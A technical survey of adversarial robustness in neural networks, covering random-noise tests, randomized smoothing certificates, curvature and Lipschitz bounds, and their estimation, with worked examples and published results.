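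The same paper considers an adversary who can choose the worst perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long, which may still be too small to notice.

### How rarely noise finds the boundary

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, worked out how unlikely random testing is to reveal a nearby boundary. Suppose an input lies at distance a from a flat boundary, and a tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius b, where b is at least a. Their first theorem states that a draw changes the label with probability at most

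½ (1 − a²/b²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of inputs. The reason is geometric. The part of the ball beyond the boundary fits inside half of a smaller ball of radius √(b² − a²), and the volume of a ball scales with the nth power of its radius. Even a slightly smaller radius leaves almost no volume when n is in the thousands.

They then tested trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate small convolutional network to distinguish each pair of classes. For each correctly classified image, they followed the loss gradient in a straight line, up to length 5, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of that length and counted the image if any caused an error. The table compares the bound for 3,072 input dimensions with the test-set results, which are medians over several class pairs.

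| Noise radius relative to the attack | Bound for one draw | Bound for any of 2,000 draws | Measured share of attackable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | 10⁻¹⁸⁹ | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, the attack worked on 94.2% of the images that ResNet50, a standard network, had classified correctly. Only 2.5% of those images changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times the size of the attack. For VGG19, an older network, the figures were 97.07% and 1.4%.

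These results confirm that noise tests can miss most adversarial examples, but the CIFAR-10 figures are far from the bound. This is partly because the attack searched along a single gradient direction, so the length it found is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the true distance is 30% of the attack's length, noise five times as long as the attack is about 17 times as long as the true distance, and about one draw in 2,000 will cross the boundary. Noise ten times as long as the attack would cross at the same rate if the attack were only 1.7 times as long as the true distance.

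The boundary may also bend toward the image in other directions, especially at these lengths. If an attack has length 1, fairly typical for these networks, noise ten times as long changes each input value by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The boundary's flatness near the original image may be a poor guide to the effect of perturbations that large.

Sutton and colleagues also show that this kind of fragility does not require a large Jacobian, which Szegedy and colleagues had suggested as a cause. In one model Sutton and colleagues use, each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres are 0.1 apart. The classifier uses the sign of a single coordinate, so its slope is 1. In 10,000 dimensions it misclassifies at most about two points in a million, because nearly all points in each ball have almost the same value of that coordinate as the centre. The typical point is therefore only about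 0.05 from the boundary.

Random noise does not reveal this fragility because there is a gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues built a second model in which the classes are two halves of a ball that meet at the boundary. As the dimension grows, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks, and the chance that noise of a fixed length changes the label does not fall to zero.

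### What errors in noise reveal

Four years earlier, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, had used the same geometry to argue that noise tests reveal a great deal. If the boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per input, that component also has standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. The noisy input crosses a boundary at distance D whenever this component exceeds D in the right direction, so the error rate μ satisfies

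μ = Φ(−D/σ), or D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

For example, suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image when σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23 from the image. The noisy copies are at distance of about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. So 99% accuracy under noise implies an adversarial example about 24 times closer to the image than the noisy copies are.

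This is compatible with the theorem of Sutton and colleagues, because the noise in the two arguments differs in size. For a flat boundary, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary to cause 1% errors with 3,072 inputs, and about 167 times as long with a 224 × 224 colour image. Noise at five or ten times the distance is too weak to produce a measurable error rate. Finding no errors at that level therefore gives very little information about the distance, but an error rate measured under stronger noise can be used to estimate it.

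That estimate depends on the boundary being roughly flat, so Ford and colleagues checked it on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error PGD found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

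For an individual image, the rate of one kind of error under noise can still be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 made a network label 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted from the poodle errors.

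The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does not assume a flat boundary, but it applies to the noisy images instead of the original. It implies that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given error rate, a flat boundary gives the greatest possible median distance to the nearest error. With σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate below about three in ten million. The five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to the limit for their error rates, so they could not have become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

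The link is weaker for unperturbed images. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network had become more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate under noise, and they attributed this to a boundary that was far from flat. They still found noise useful for exposing bad defences, because several published defences later found to rely on gradient masking had also failed to improve accuracy under Gaussian noise.

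### Training against one kind of perturbation

If no perturbation within a radius changes the decision, then no random perturbation within that radius does either. The reverse does not follow, and experiments on training show a similar asymmetry. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks across seven datasets and ten architectures. It measured both robust accuracy under attack and *probabilistic robustness*, the probability that a network classifies a randomly perturbed input correctly. Adversarial training usually improved both, and in most cases it did better on both than methods designed for random perturbations. Those methods gave less protection against attacks but kept higher accuracy on unperturbed images.

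Findings differ on whether training on noise helps against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the average distance to the nearest error, though less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in susceptibility, and a large loss of accuracy. The measure Sutton and colleagues used may explain part of the difference, because it counts an image as susceptible if an attack of any length up to 5 succeeds. If noise training moved the boundary from a distance of 0.5 to 1.5, the image would still count as susceptible.

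### From noise to a certificate

Randomized smoothing changes the classifier so that the relation between noise errors and distance becomes a guarantee. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) considered all networks that give the top label to at least a share p of the noisy copies, and found the one that loses that label fastest as the input moves. With two classes, this network has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. Moving the input by a distance r reduces its share for the top label from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). Any other network keeps at least as large a share, so the smoothed classifier's label is guaranteed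 not to change within this distance, called the certified radius. If σ = 0.25 and the network gives the same label to 99% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.58. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the top label's probability and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's.

The formula is the one Ford and colleagues used, with p in place of 1 − μ. Their estimate could fail if the boundary was curved. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula gives a lower limit. The certificate does not apply to the original network, which may have adversarial examples very close to the input.

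Smoothing also limits a derivative. Cohen and colleagues cite a later proof that if q(x) is the probability of a label under the noise, then Φ⁻¹(q(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. More noise therefore lowers the bound on the slope, but it also makes the images harder to recognize. On ImageNet in 2019, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified correct answer within an l2 radius of 0.5 for 49%. Certifying a radius of 3 required σ = 1, which reduced accuracy on unperturbed images to 44%, and only 12% of images had a certified correct answer at that radius.

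Sutton and colleagues object that methods based on random noise need exponentially many samples to find even one harmful perturbation. This is a good objection to using noise to search the original network for flaws, but smoothing does not need to find them, because flaws that affect very few noisy copies hardly change the vote. The number of samples does limit the radius that can be certified. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 3.8σ. The number of samples needed grows rapidly for much larger radii, but it depends on the radius relative to σ and not directly on the number of inputs.

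### Changing only a few inputs

An adversary who controls only a few sensors or pixels cannot use the full gradient. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues ran PGD on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet but let it change only a random subset of the input values. Under an l∞ limit, the attack's success depended almost entirely on the perturbation radius multiplied by the share of input values it could change. Under an l2 limit, it depended on the radius multiplied by the square root of that share.

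The difference comes from the dual norms. A random 1% of the coordinates accounts for about 1% of the gradient's l1 norm but about 10% of its l2 norm. An adversary restricted to those coordinates therefore needs 100 times the l∞ radius to achieve the same first-order effect, or ten times the l2 radius, as in the subspace result above.

An adversary who can choose which inputs to change may do much better, depending on how the network's sensitivity is distributed. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied four networks that predict pressure and velocity throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs. Let sᵢ be the length of column i of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly input i affects all the outputs together. They defined the *effective perturbation dimension* as

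(Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

The effective dimension is 1 if only one input matters and 102 if all the inputs matter equally. Because its denominator is the squared Frobenius norm, it depends on how sensitivity is spread across the inputs, not on its total. The column for the most sensitive input has a length of at least the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the effective dimension.

The four networks had errors between 1.3% and 1.5% on ordinary data. Roy and colleagues then used a gradient-free search to find changes to one, three or ten inputs, within physically plausible limits, that raised the error in the predicted fields above 30%. The Frobenius norms in the table are approximate because they come from the published averages of the column lengths and effective dimensions.

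| Network | Effective dimension | Frobenius norm | Success with 1 input | With 3 inputs | With 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.030 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.039 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.040 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.042 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

The last three networks have almost the same Frobenius norm, but attacks that change three inputs succeed against S-DeepONet far more often than against the other two. Total sensitivity alone is therefore a poor guide for this kind of attack, and concentration alone isn't enough either. POD-DeepONet has the most concentrated sensitivity and is the easiest to attack through a single input, but it has almost no other sensitive inputs, so changing more of them helps the attack little.

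Roy and colleagues conclude that both concentration and magnitude matter, and they attribute POD-DeepONet's resistance partly to its low average column length. That average is low largely because nearly all the network's sensitivity sits in one column, so it is partly another measure of concentration. Their more convincing explanation is that the network builds its output from only 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the predicted field can become.

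Random changes to a few inputs were again a weak test. Random changes to three inputs succeeded against S-DeepONet on 1.0% of the test samples, compared with 94.5% for the search.

### Measures for noise and for the worst direction

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) propose a noise test that needs only a network's outputs. They add Gaussian noise to the test data many times and report the level that the network's error stays below in 95% of the trials. As the amount of noise increases, this level is flat at first, then rises steeply and finally levels off.

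The Jacobian explains why the error rises slowly at first as noise increases. In the linear approximation, noise with standard deviation s adds s² times the Jacobian's average squared Frobenius norm to the mean squared error, so halving the noise cuts the added error to a quarter. On MNIST, the reported error level doubled when the noise in each pixel reached about 15% of that pixel's usual variation. This figure is useful for judging the effect of a poor sensor, but it averages over directions, so it does not measure what an adversary could do.

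*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity in the worst direction instead. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the input moves. For class probabilities pᵢ, the matrix is the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ weighted by pᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of log pᵢ with respect to the input. The matrix's spectral norm gives the largest change in the probabilities for a very short step of a given length.

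Random probing is a poor way to find this norm, because a random vector in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Zhang and colleagues instead use a much smaller matrix with the same largest eigenvalue and only one row and column per class. The same method works for the spectral norm of a Jacobian. Ten input gradients and a 10 × 10 matrix are enough to find the worst first-order direction exactly for a network with ten logits, even if it has 150,528 inputs.

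They also state that the Fisher norm is at most the largest value of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) times the squared spectral norm of the logit Jacobian. This bound is missing a factor of 2. In the little network at (1, 0.8), it gives 2.06, but the Fisher norm is 4.12. With the factor included, the bound is correct, and the Fisher norm in this example equals it.

A more serious problem is that the measure, like the loss gradient, depends on the network's confidence. Zhang and colleagues take confidence as a sign of a stable region. Multiplying the small network's logits by 20 makes it more confident and reduces its Fisher norm at (1, 0.8) from 4.12 to 0.04, but doesn't move the decision boundary.

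## How far from the input the derivative stays informative

All of these measures come from derivatives at a single input. How far from that input they remain accurate depends on the curvature.

### A bound that includes curvature

Suppose the predicted class leads a rival by m at some input, the gradient of that lead has l2 norm g, and the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. For a twice-differentiable network, H is a bound on the spectral norm of the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives. At a distance t from the input, the gradient's norm is at most g + Ht. Adding up this largest possible slope from 0 to r shows that the lead falls by at most

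g r + H r²/2.

The lead therefore stays positive as long as r is less than

(√(g² + 2Hm) − g) / H.

If m = 1, g = 0.1 and H = 2, the linear estimate of the distance to a tie is m/g = 10, but the guaranteed radius is only about 0.95. The function 1 − 0.1x − x² has these values at x = 0 and reaches zero at about 0.95, so no larger radius can be guaranteed from these three numbers.

Reducing the gradient further hardly helps in this example. Setting g = 0 gives a guaranteed radius of 1, while halving H and leaving g unchanged gives 1.32. The linear estimate is close to the guaranteed radius only when g is much larger than √(2Hm), which is 2 here.

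An extreme case is a network with one input x whose lead equals cos(50x). At x = 0 the lead is 1 and its derivative is zero, so the linear approximation predicts that no perturbation changes the decision. The lead actually becomes negative just past x = 0.0314, which changes the decision. The second derivative has a maximum size of 2,500, and setting H = 2,500 in the formula gives a guaranteed radius of 0.0283, slightly less than the true distance.

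A valid H is hard to find in practice for a deep network. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) derived an upper bound for networks with differentiable activations. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) extended this to more architectures and norms, and proved the closed formula above, taking the smallest radius over all rival classes. It builds up H layer by layer. When a function f feeds into a function g, the curvature of the combined function is at most f's curvature times g's Lipschitz constant, plus g's curvature times the square of f's Lipschitz constant.

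A six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on this curvature bound classified 62.1% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified correct answer for 52.1% at an l2 radius of 0.14. The same architecture with standard training reached 61.9% on unperturbed images but had no certified answers, most likely because its computed curvature bound was too large to be useful.

The same reasoning can also prove that a network is fragile. Moving a distance r in the steepest direction reduces the lead by at least g r − H r²/2, so if g² is at least 2Hm, some perturbation no longer than (g − √(g² − 2Hm))/H produces a tie. Entesari and colleagues combined both kinds of proof to show that another CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at radius 0.14 was between 47.2% and 49.7%.

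Leaving out the gradient is as much of a mistake as leaving out the curvature. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) gives a counterexample to a published certificate that omitted the gradient term. According to the certificate, no perturbation shorter than 0.0299 would raise the loss by more than 0.0001, but one of length 0.01 raised it by 0.0023. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends the analysis to third order, with a method for bounding how fast the Hessian changes in smooth fully connected networks.

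### Networks with no finite curvature bound

These formulas don't apply directly to ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps at the edges of the linear regions, where no finite H can bound how fast it changes. The derivative at an input predicts the change in output exactly as far as the nearest edge, but it doesn't determine the slope beyond that edge.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give a formula for the distance to that edge. The formula divides the absolute value of what each hidden unit receives by the norm of that value's gradient with respect to the network's input, then takes the smallest result. In the little network at (1, 0.4), the units receive 1.6 and −0.2, and both gradients have norm 2.24, so the nearest edge is 0.09 away. That is about a fifth of the distance to the nearest tie.

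The edges are much closer in larger networks. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST and found that the average distance to the nearest edge stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons. With 192 hidden neurons, that distance is between about 0.002 and 0.008. Changing every pixel by 0.1 moves the input a distance of 2.8, so it can cross many edges.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest using the distance from an input to the nearest edge of its region as a rough lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, since two inputs in the same region are unlikely to get different labels. This limit is probably far too cautious in a large network, because crossing an edge switches a single unit on or off, which may barely affect the overall slope. Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) report in *How Local Is Local Enough?* that Zhang and Wu found the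 gradient changes little between neighbouring regions, so a linear prediction can stay accurate across many of them.

What matters is the total error that builds up over the perturbation. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, use this error directly, which avoids second derivatives. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the loss can exceed its linear prediction, over all inputs and all perturbations of length up to ε. Their loss is the negative of the margin, so for a correctly classified input with margin m, no perturbation shorter than ε changes the decision if

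(m − ω(ε)) / g ≥ ε,

where g is now the dual norm of the gradient. In a smooth network, ω(ε) is at most Hε²/2, and the worked example again gives 0.95. If ω(ε) is larger than the margin, the condition fails however small g is.

For real networks, ω can only be estimated. Finlay and Oberman sampled many errors and fitted a statistical distribution to the largest ones, so their published radii are heuristics rather than certificates. For one CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty, the estimate implied an error rate of at most 55.3% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, but their attacks made the network misclassify 58.7% of the images they tried.

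### Training networks to be less curved

If curvature limits robustness, reducing it should help. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first measured how adversarial training affects curvature. They took a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned it on adversarial examples, and estimated the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian before and after. They did this by comparing gradients a finite distance apart, because the logits of a ReLU network have zero Hessian inside each linear region. The largest eigenvalues were much smaller after the fine-tuning.

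Attacks on the two networks gave results that fit this. With changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, the original network classified 38% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly linear, a single gradient step, as in FGSM, finds a perturbation close to the worst one.

To test whether low curvature was a cause of the robustness or a side effect, they trained for it directly. Their method, CURE, penalizes the squared length of

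∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x),

where ∇L is the loss gradient, z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h is a fixed distance. This direction is a good choice because the loss tends to curve strongly along it. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the original network, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

Twenty passes through the training data with this penalty raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for full adversarial training. Accuracy on unperturbed images dropped from 94.9% to 81.2% with CURE and to 79.4% with adversarial training. On a larger network, an attack that does not use gradients did no better than PGD, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

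Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured nonlinearity over the whole permitted radius. Their measure, γ, is the largest absolute difference between the actual loss and its linear prediction for any perturbation within the radius. The change in loss can't exceed the first-order change plus γ. They adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps:

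| PGD steps in training | Approximate size of γ | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

Training against a one-step or two-step attack made the loss so uneven that short attacks failed, but a stronger attack could still fool the network on every image.

The same paper proposes local linearity regularization, which penalizes γ together with the first-order change at the point where the linear prediction is worst. On CIFAR-10 it reached a robust accuracy of 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 45.5% for CURE on the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255 it reached 47.0% after 7 hours of training, compared with 39.7% after 36 hours for adversarial training. At 16/255 both methods failed, with robust accuracies of about 6%.

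These experiments are good evidence that reducing nonlinearity improves robustness, but they don't separate the effect of curvature from that of gradient size. Qin and colleagues prove that for cross-entropy, a small γ also limits the first-order change if a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. The loss is a curved function of the logits, so it can stay nearly linear over the whole radius only if the logits change little in ways that affect it. Penalizing γ alone, with two attack steps during training, was enough to reach 44.5% robust accuracy. The loss's curvature and gradient also both depend on the network's confidence.

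Later work has reduced the computation the penalty needs. *SORA* (2026) describes ELLE, a method Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024. ELLE picks two random points near the input and a third on the line between them, then penalizes the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the losses at the other two. This takes three runs of the network and no input gradients. ELLE helps prevent the failure shown in the first rows of the table, even with large perturbations and long training.

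Too little curvature can also reduce robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used activation functions with adjustable curvature. Across several architectures, datasets and forms of adversarial training, robustness was best when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They argue that below that range, the network can't represent complicated enough functions.

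### How far the linear prediction holds in trained networks

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how far from an image the Jacobian's linear prediction holds in seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features. They moved each of 1,000 ImageNet images in 2,048 random directions and compared the features' movement with the prediction. For each image, they recorded the distance at which the average squared length or average direction of the features' movement first differed from the prediction by more than about 10%. They give distances in gray levels, where one gray level is a root-mean-square change of one step on the 255-step scale.

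The median distance was between 0.05 and 0.31 gray levels, depending on the encoder. Storing an image with 8 bits per pixel typically introduces a rounding error of about 0.29 gray levels, so rounding alone can move an image outside the range where its derivative is accurate.

Beyond that range, the error depends on the direction. In random directions, the features at first moved farther than predicted. The squared movement peaked at 1.3 to 8 times the prediction and fell below it only at larger distances. In the direction where the Jacobian predicts the greatest response, the features moved much less than predicted, and at 1.17 gray levels the squared movement was at most 3.2% of the prediction. The Frobenius norm can therefore understate the effect of moderate noise, while the spectral norm greatly overstates the effect of a step in the direction of greatest predicted response. The network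 may still be vulnerable at this distance, since another direction may be more harmful.

Adversarial training shrank the derivative but did not extend the range over which it stays informative. In ResNet-50 networks trained with increasingly large perturbations, the median range stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 gray levels, while the predicted squared movement fell by a factor of about 1,700. The actual squared movement fell much less, and its peak rose from 2.6 to 658 times the prediction. These medians imply that the derivative became about 41 times smaller, but the peak response per unit of perturbation became less than three times smaller.

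This seems to contradict the finding that adversarial training makes the loss more linear. The results probably differ because Qin and colleagues measured the absolute error of the linear prediction, while Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the error relative to the prediction. In the second-order bound, the curvature term reaches 10% of the gradient term at r = 0.2g/H. If training divides both g and H by ten, this distance stays the same, but the largest possible change at every distance is ten times smaller.

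The short range is also surprising because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attributed much of adversarial vulnerability to first-order effects at a radius of about 1.3 gray levels. For at least 94% of the images in the newer study, that radius is beyond the range where the gradient's prediction is accurate to within 10%. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used smaller networks, which may explain some of the difference, but a gradient can also be useful well beyond that range.

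In Szymkowiak and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet classifiers, moving images by 0.36 gray levels along the sign of a gradient changed a confidence score in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of them, though typically by only 31% to 64% of the predicted amount. The first step of DeepFool, which would reach the decision boundary if the network were linear, changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images, depending on the classifier, but it typically moved the gap between the two classes' scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. These steps were very short, with median lengths between 0.06 and 0.13 gray levels. The boundaries of undefended networks are so close to the input that the gradient gives a fair idea of the distance before curvature makes it unreliable. Ranking networks by vulnerability requires even less accuracy, because it is enough that networks with larger gradients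 tend to have closer boundaries.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Tiana C. (2026) trained networks on adversarial examples computed from a linearization instead of a step-by-step search. These networks matched networks trained with 40 steps of PGD for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the input's length, and networks trained with three steps for perturbations of up to 2%, but were less robust beyond that.

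## Lipschitz constants: from one point to a whole region

A curvature bound guarantees a radius by limiting how fast the derivative can grow as the input moves away from the starting point. A Lipschitz constant limits the size of the derivative throughout a region, which is simpler and also works for ReLU networks, whose derivatives are discontinuous.

### The largest derivative in a region

Let f be a single output of a network, such as the lead of one class over another, and suppose that f is differentiable throughout a convex open region. Its local Lipschitz constant there is

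L = sup ‖∇f(x)‖∗,

where the supremum runs over every x in the region and ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation.

L is large enough to bound how much f changes between any two points in the region. Because the region is convex, the straight line between them stays inside it. At each point on the line, f changes by at most the dual norm of its gradient per unit of distance, so the total change is at most L times the distance between the two points. No smaller number works, because at a point where the dual norm is close to L, a very short step in the worst direction changes f by nearly L times the step's length.

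Jordan and Dimakis extended this to networks with several outputs and to functions with kinks, including ReLU networks. At a kink, they replace the missing derivative with the *generalized Jacobian*, the set containing the limits of the Jacobians at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. The Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the norms of all such matrices in the region. In l2, this norm is the spectral norm. Their theorem is stated for any open region, but the region must also be convex. For example, a function that equals 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has zero derivative throughout both, but its Lipschitz constant is above zero because its value differs between them.

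*What training reveals about neural network complexity* (Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka, 2021) describes the Lipschitz constant of a single-output ReLU network as the largest gradient norm across its linear regions. The derivative at one input is therefore only a lower bound on the constant for a region around it. At (1, 0.4), the margin gradient of the little network has norm 2.24. This is also the Lipschitz constant in a ball around that input with a radius of up to 0.089, the distance at which the second hidden unit switches on. In any larger ball, the constant is 4.24.

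Software can also report a wrong derivative at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0 because it takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for almost all choices of weights, this error cannot occur. Their example is an exception because both units switch at the same point. The error matters most when searching for the largest derivative over all inputs, since the result could come from the one point where the reported value is wrong.

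### From a constant to a certificate

Suppose that L is the l2 Lipschitz constant of all the logits together. If a perturbation of length r changes the top logit by a and a rival's logit by b, then a² + b² is at most L²r². The lead shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, which is at most √2 times √(a² + b²), and therefore at most √2 L r. The worst case is a top logit that falls by as much as the rival rises. If the margin is m, no perturbation shorter than

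m / (√2 L)

changes the decision. For example, if L = 1 and the two highest logits are 2.0 and 1.3, the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.49.

The formula gives too small a radius when logits rise and fall together. Take a network with one input x and logits 5x and 4x. Its Lipschitz constant is √41, or about 6.4, so at x = 2, where the margin is 2, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.22. The difference between the logits is x, which has a constant of 1, and dividing the margin by that constant gives the true distance to the decision boundary, 2. For this reason, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, bound the constant of each logit difference separately and take the smallest resulting radius.

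A local constant that holds only within distance R of the input can certify a radius of at most R. In the little network at (1, 0.4), the local constant of 2.24 is smaller than the global constant of 4.24, but it holds only out to 0.089. It therefore certifies at most 0.089, while the global constant certifies 0.38.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) shows that a margin is a poor measure of robustness without a Lipschitz constant. On one CIFAR-10 image, it compares a standard ResNet-56 with a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The other network's margin was only 0.34, 30 times smaller, but its certified radius was about 0.24, meaning that its decision was guaranteed not to change within that distance.

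Only an upper bound on L gives a certificate, because an estimate below the true constant makes the radius too large. Since a certified decision can still be wrong, researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a stated radius.

### Estimating the constant

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the spectral norms of its layers. For a network of linear layers and ReLUs, this product is a valid upper bound because a ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. It takes almost no time to compute, but it assumes the worst case, in which every layer passes on the perturbation in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no ReLU blocks any of it.

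*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses more information about the activations to compute an upper bound on the l2 constant. When a ReLU's input changes by s, its output changes by some t between 0 and s, so t(s − t) is never negative. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative weight, adds the results, and looks for the weights that prove the smallest bound. This search is a *semidefinite program*, an optimization problem whose main constraint is that a matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

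The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is a small case where this helps. Each of its two layers has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, but the true constant is 1. If x changes by a and the outputs of the two units change by u and v, then

a² − (u + v)² = 2[u(a − u) + v(−a − v)] + (a − u + v)².

The ReLU inequality makes both terms in the square brackets nonnegative, so the output change u + v is never larger in size than a, and the constant is therefore at most 1.

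*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method, but far less scalable than the product of norms. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) split LipSDP's large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which speeds it up for deeper networks without losing accuracy. LipLT, a method by Fazlyab and colleagues, gives up some accuracy to scale much better. For ReLU networks, it amounts to writing ReLU(y) as y/2 + |y|/2 and combining the linear halves across layers before taking any norms. For |x|, the linear halves cancel, and the bound is again 1.

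Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes the local constant exactly for the l1 and l∞ norms. It represents each ReLU's on or off state with a binary variable, writes the gradient calculation as linear constraints, and uses a mixed-integer solver to find the largest gradient norm in the region. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1 gives LipLP, a looser upper bound that is faster to compute.

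LipMIP can take exponential time, and any exact method probably needs more than polynomial time on some networks. Earlier work showed that computing the l2 constant exactly is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis proved that even a rough approximation is hard for l1 and l∞. Assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) for any fixed c above zero, where d grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs and neurons. This result concerns the worst case, so good bounds may still be possible for particular networks.

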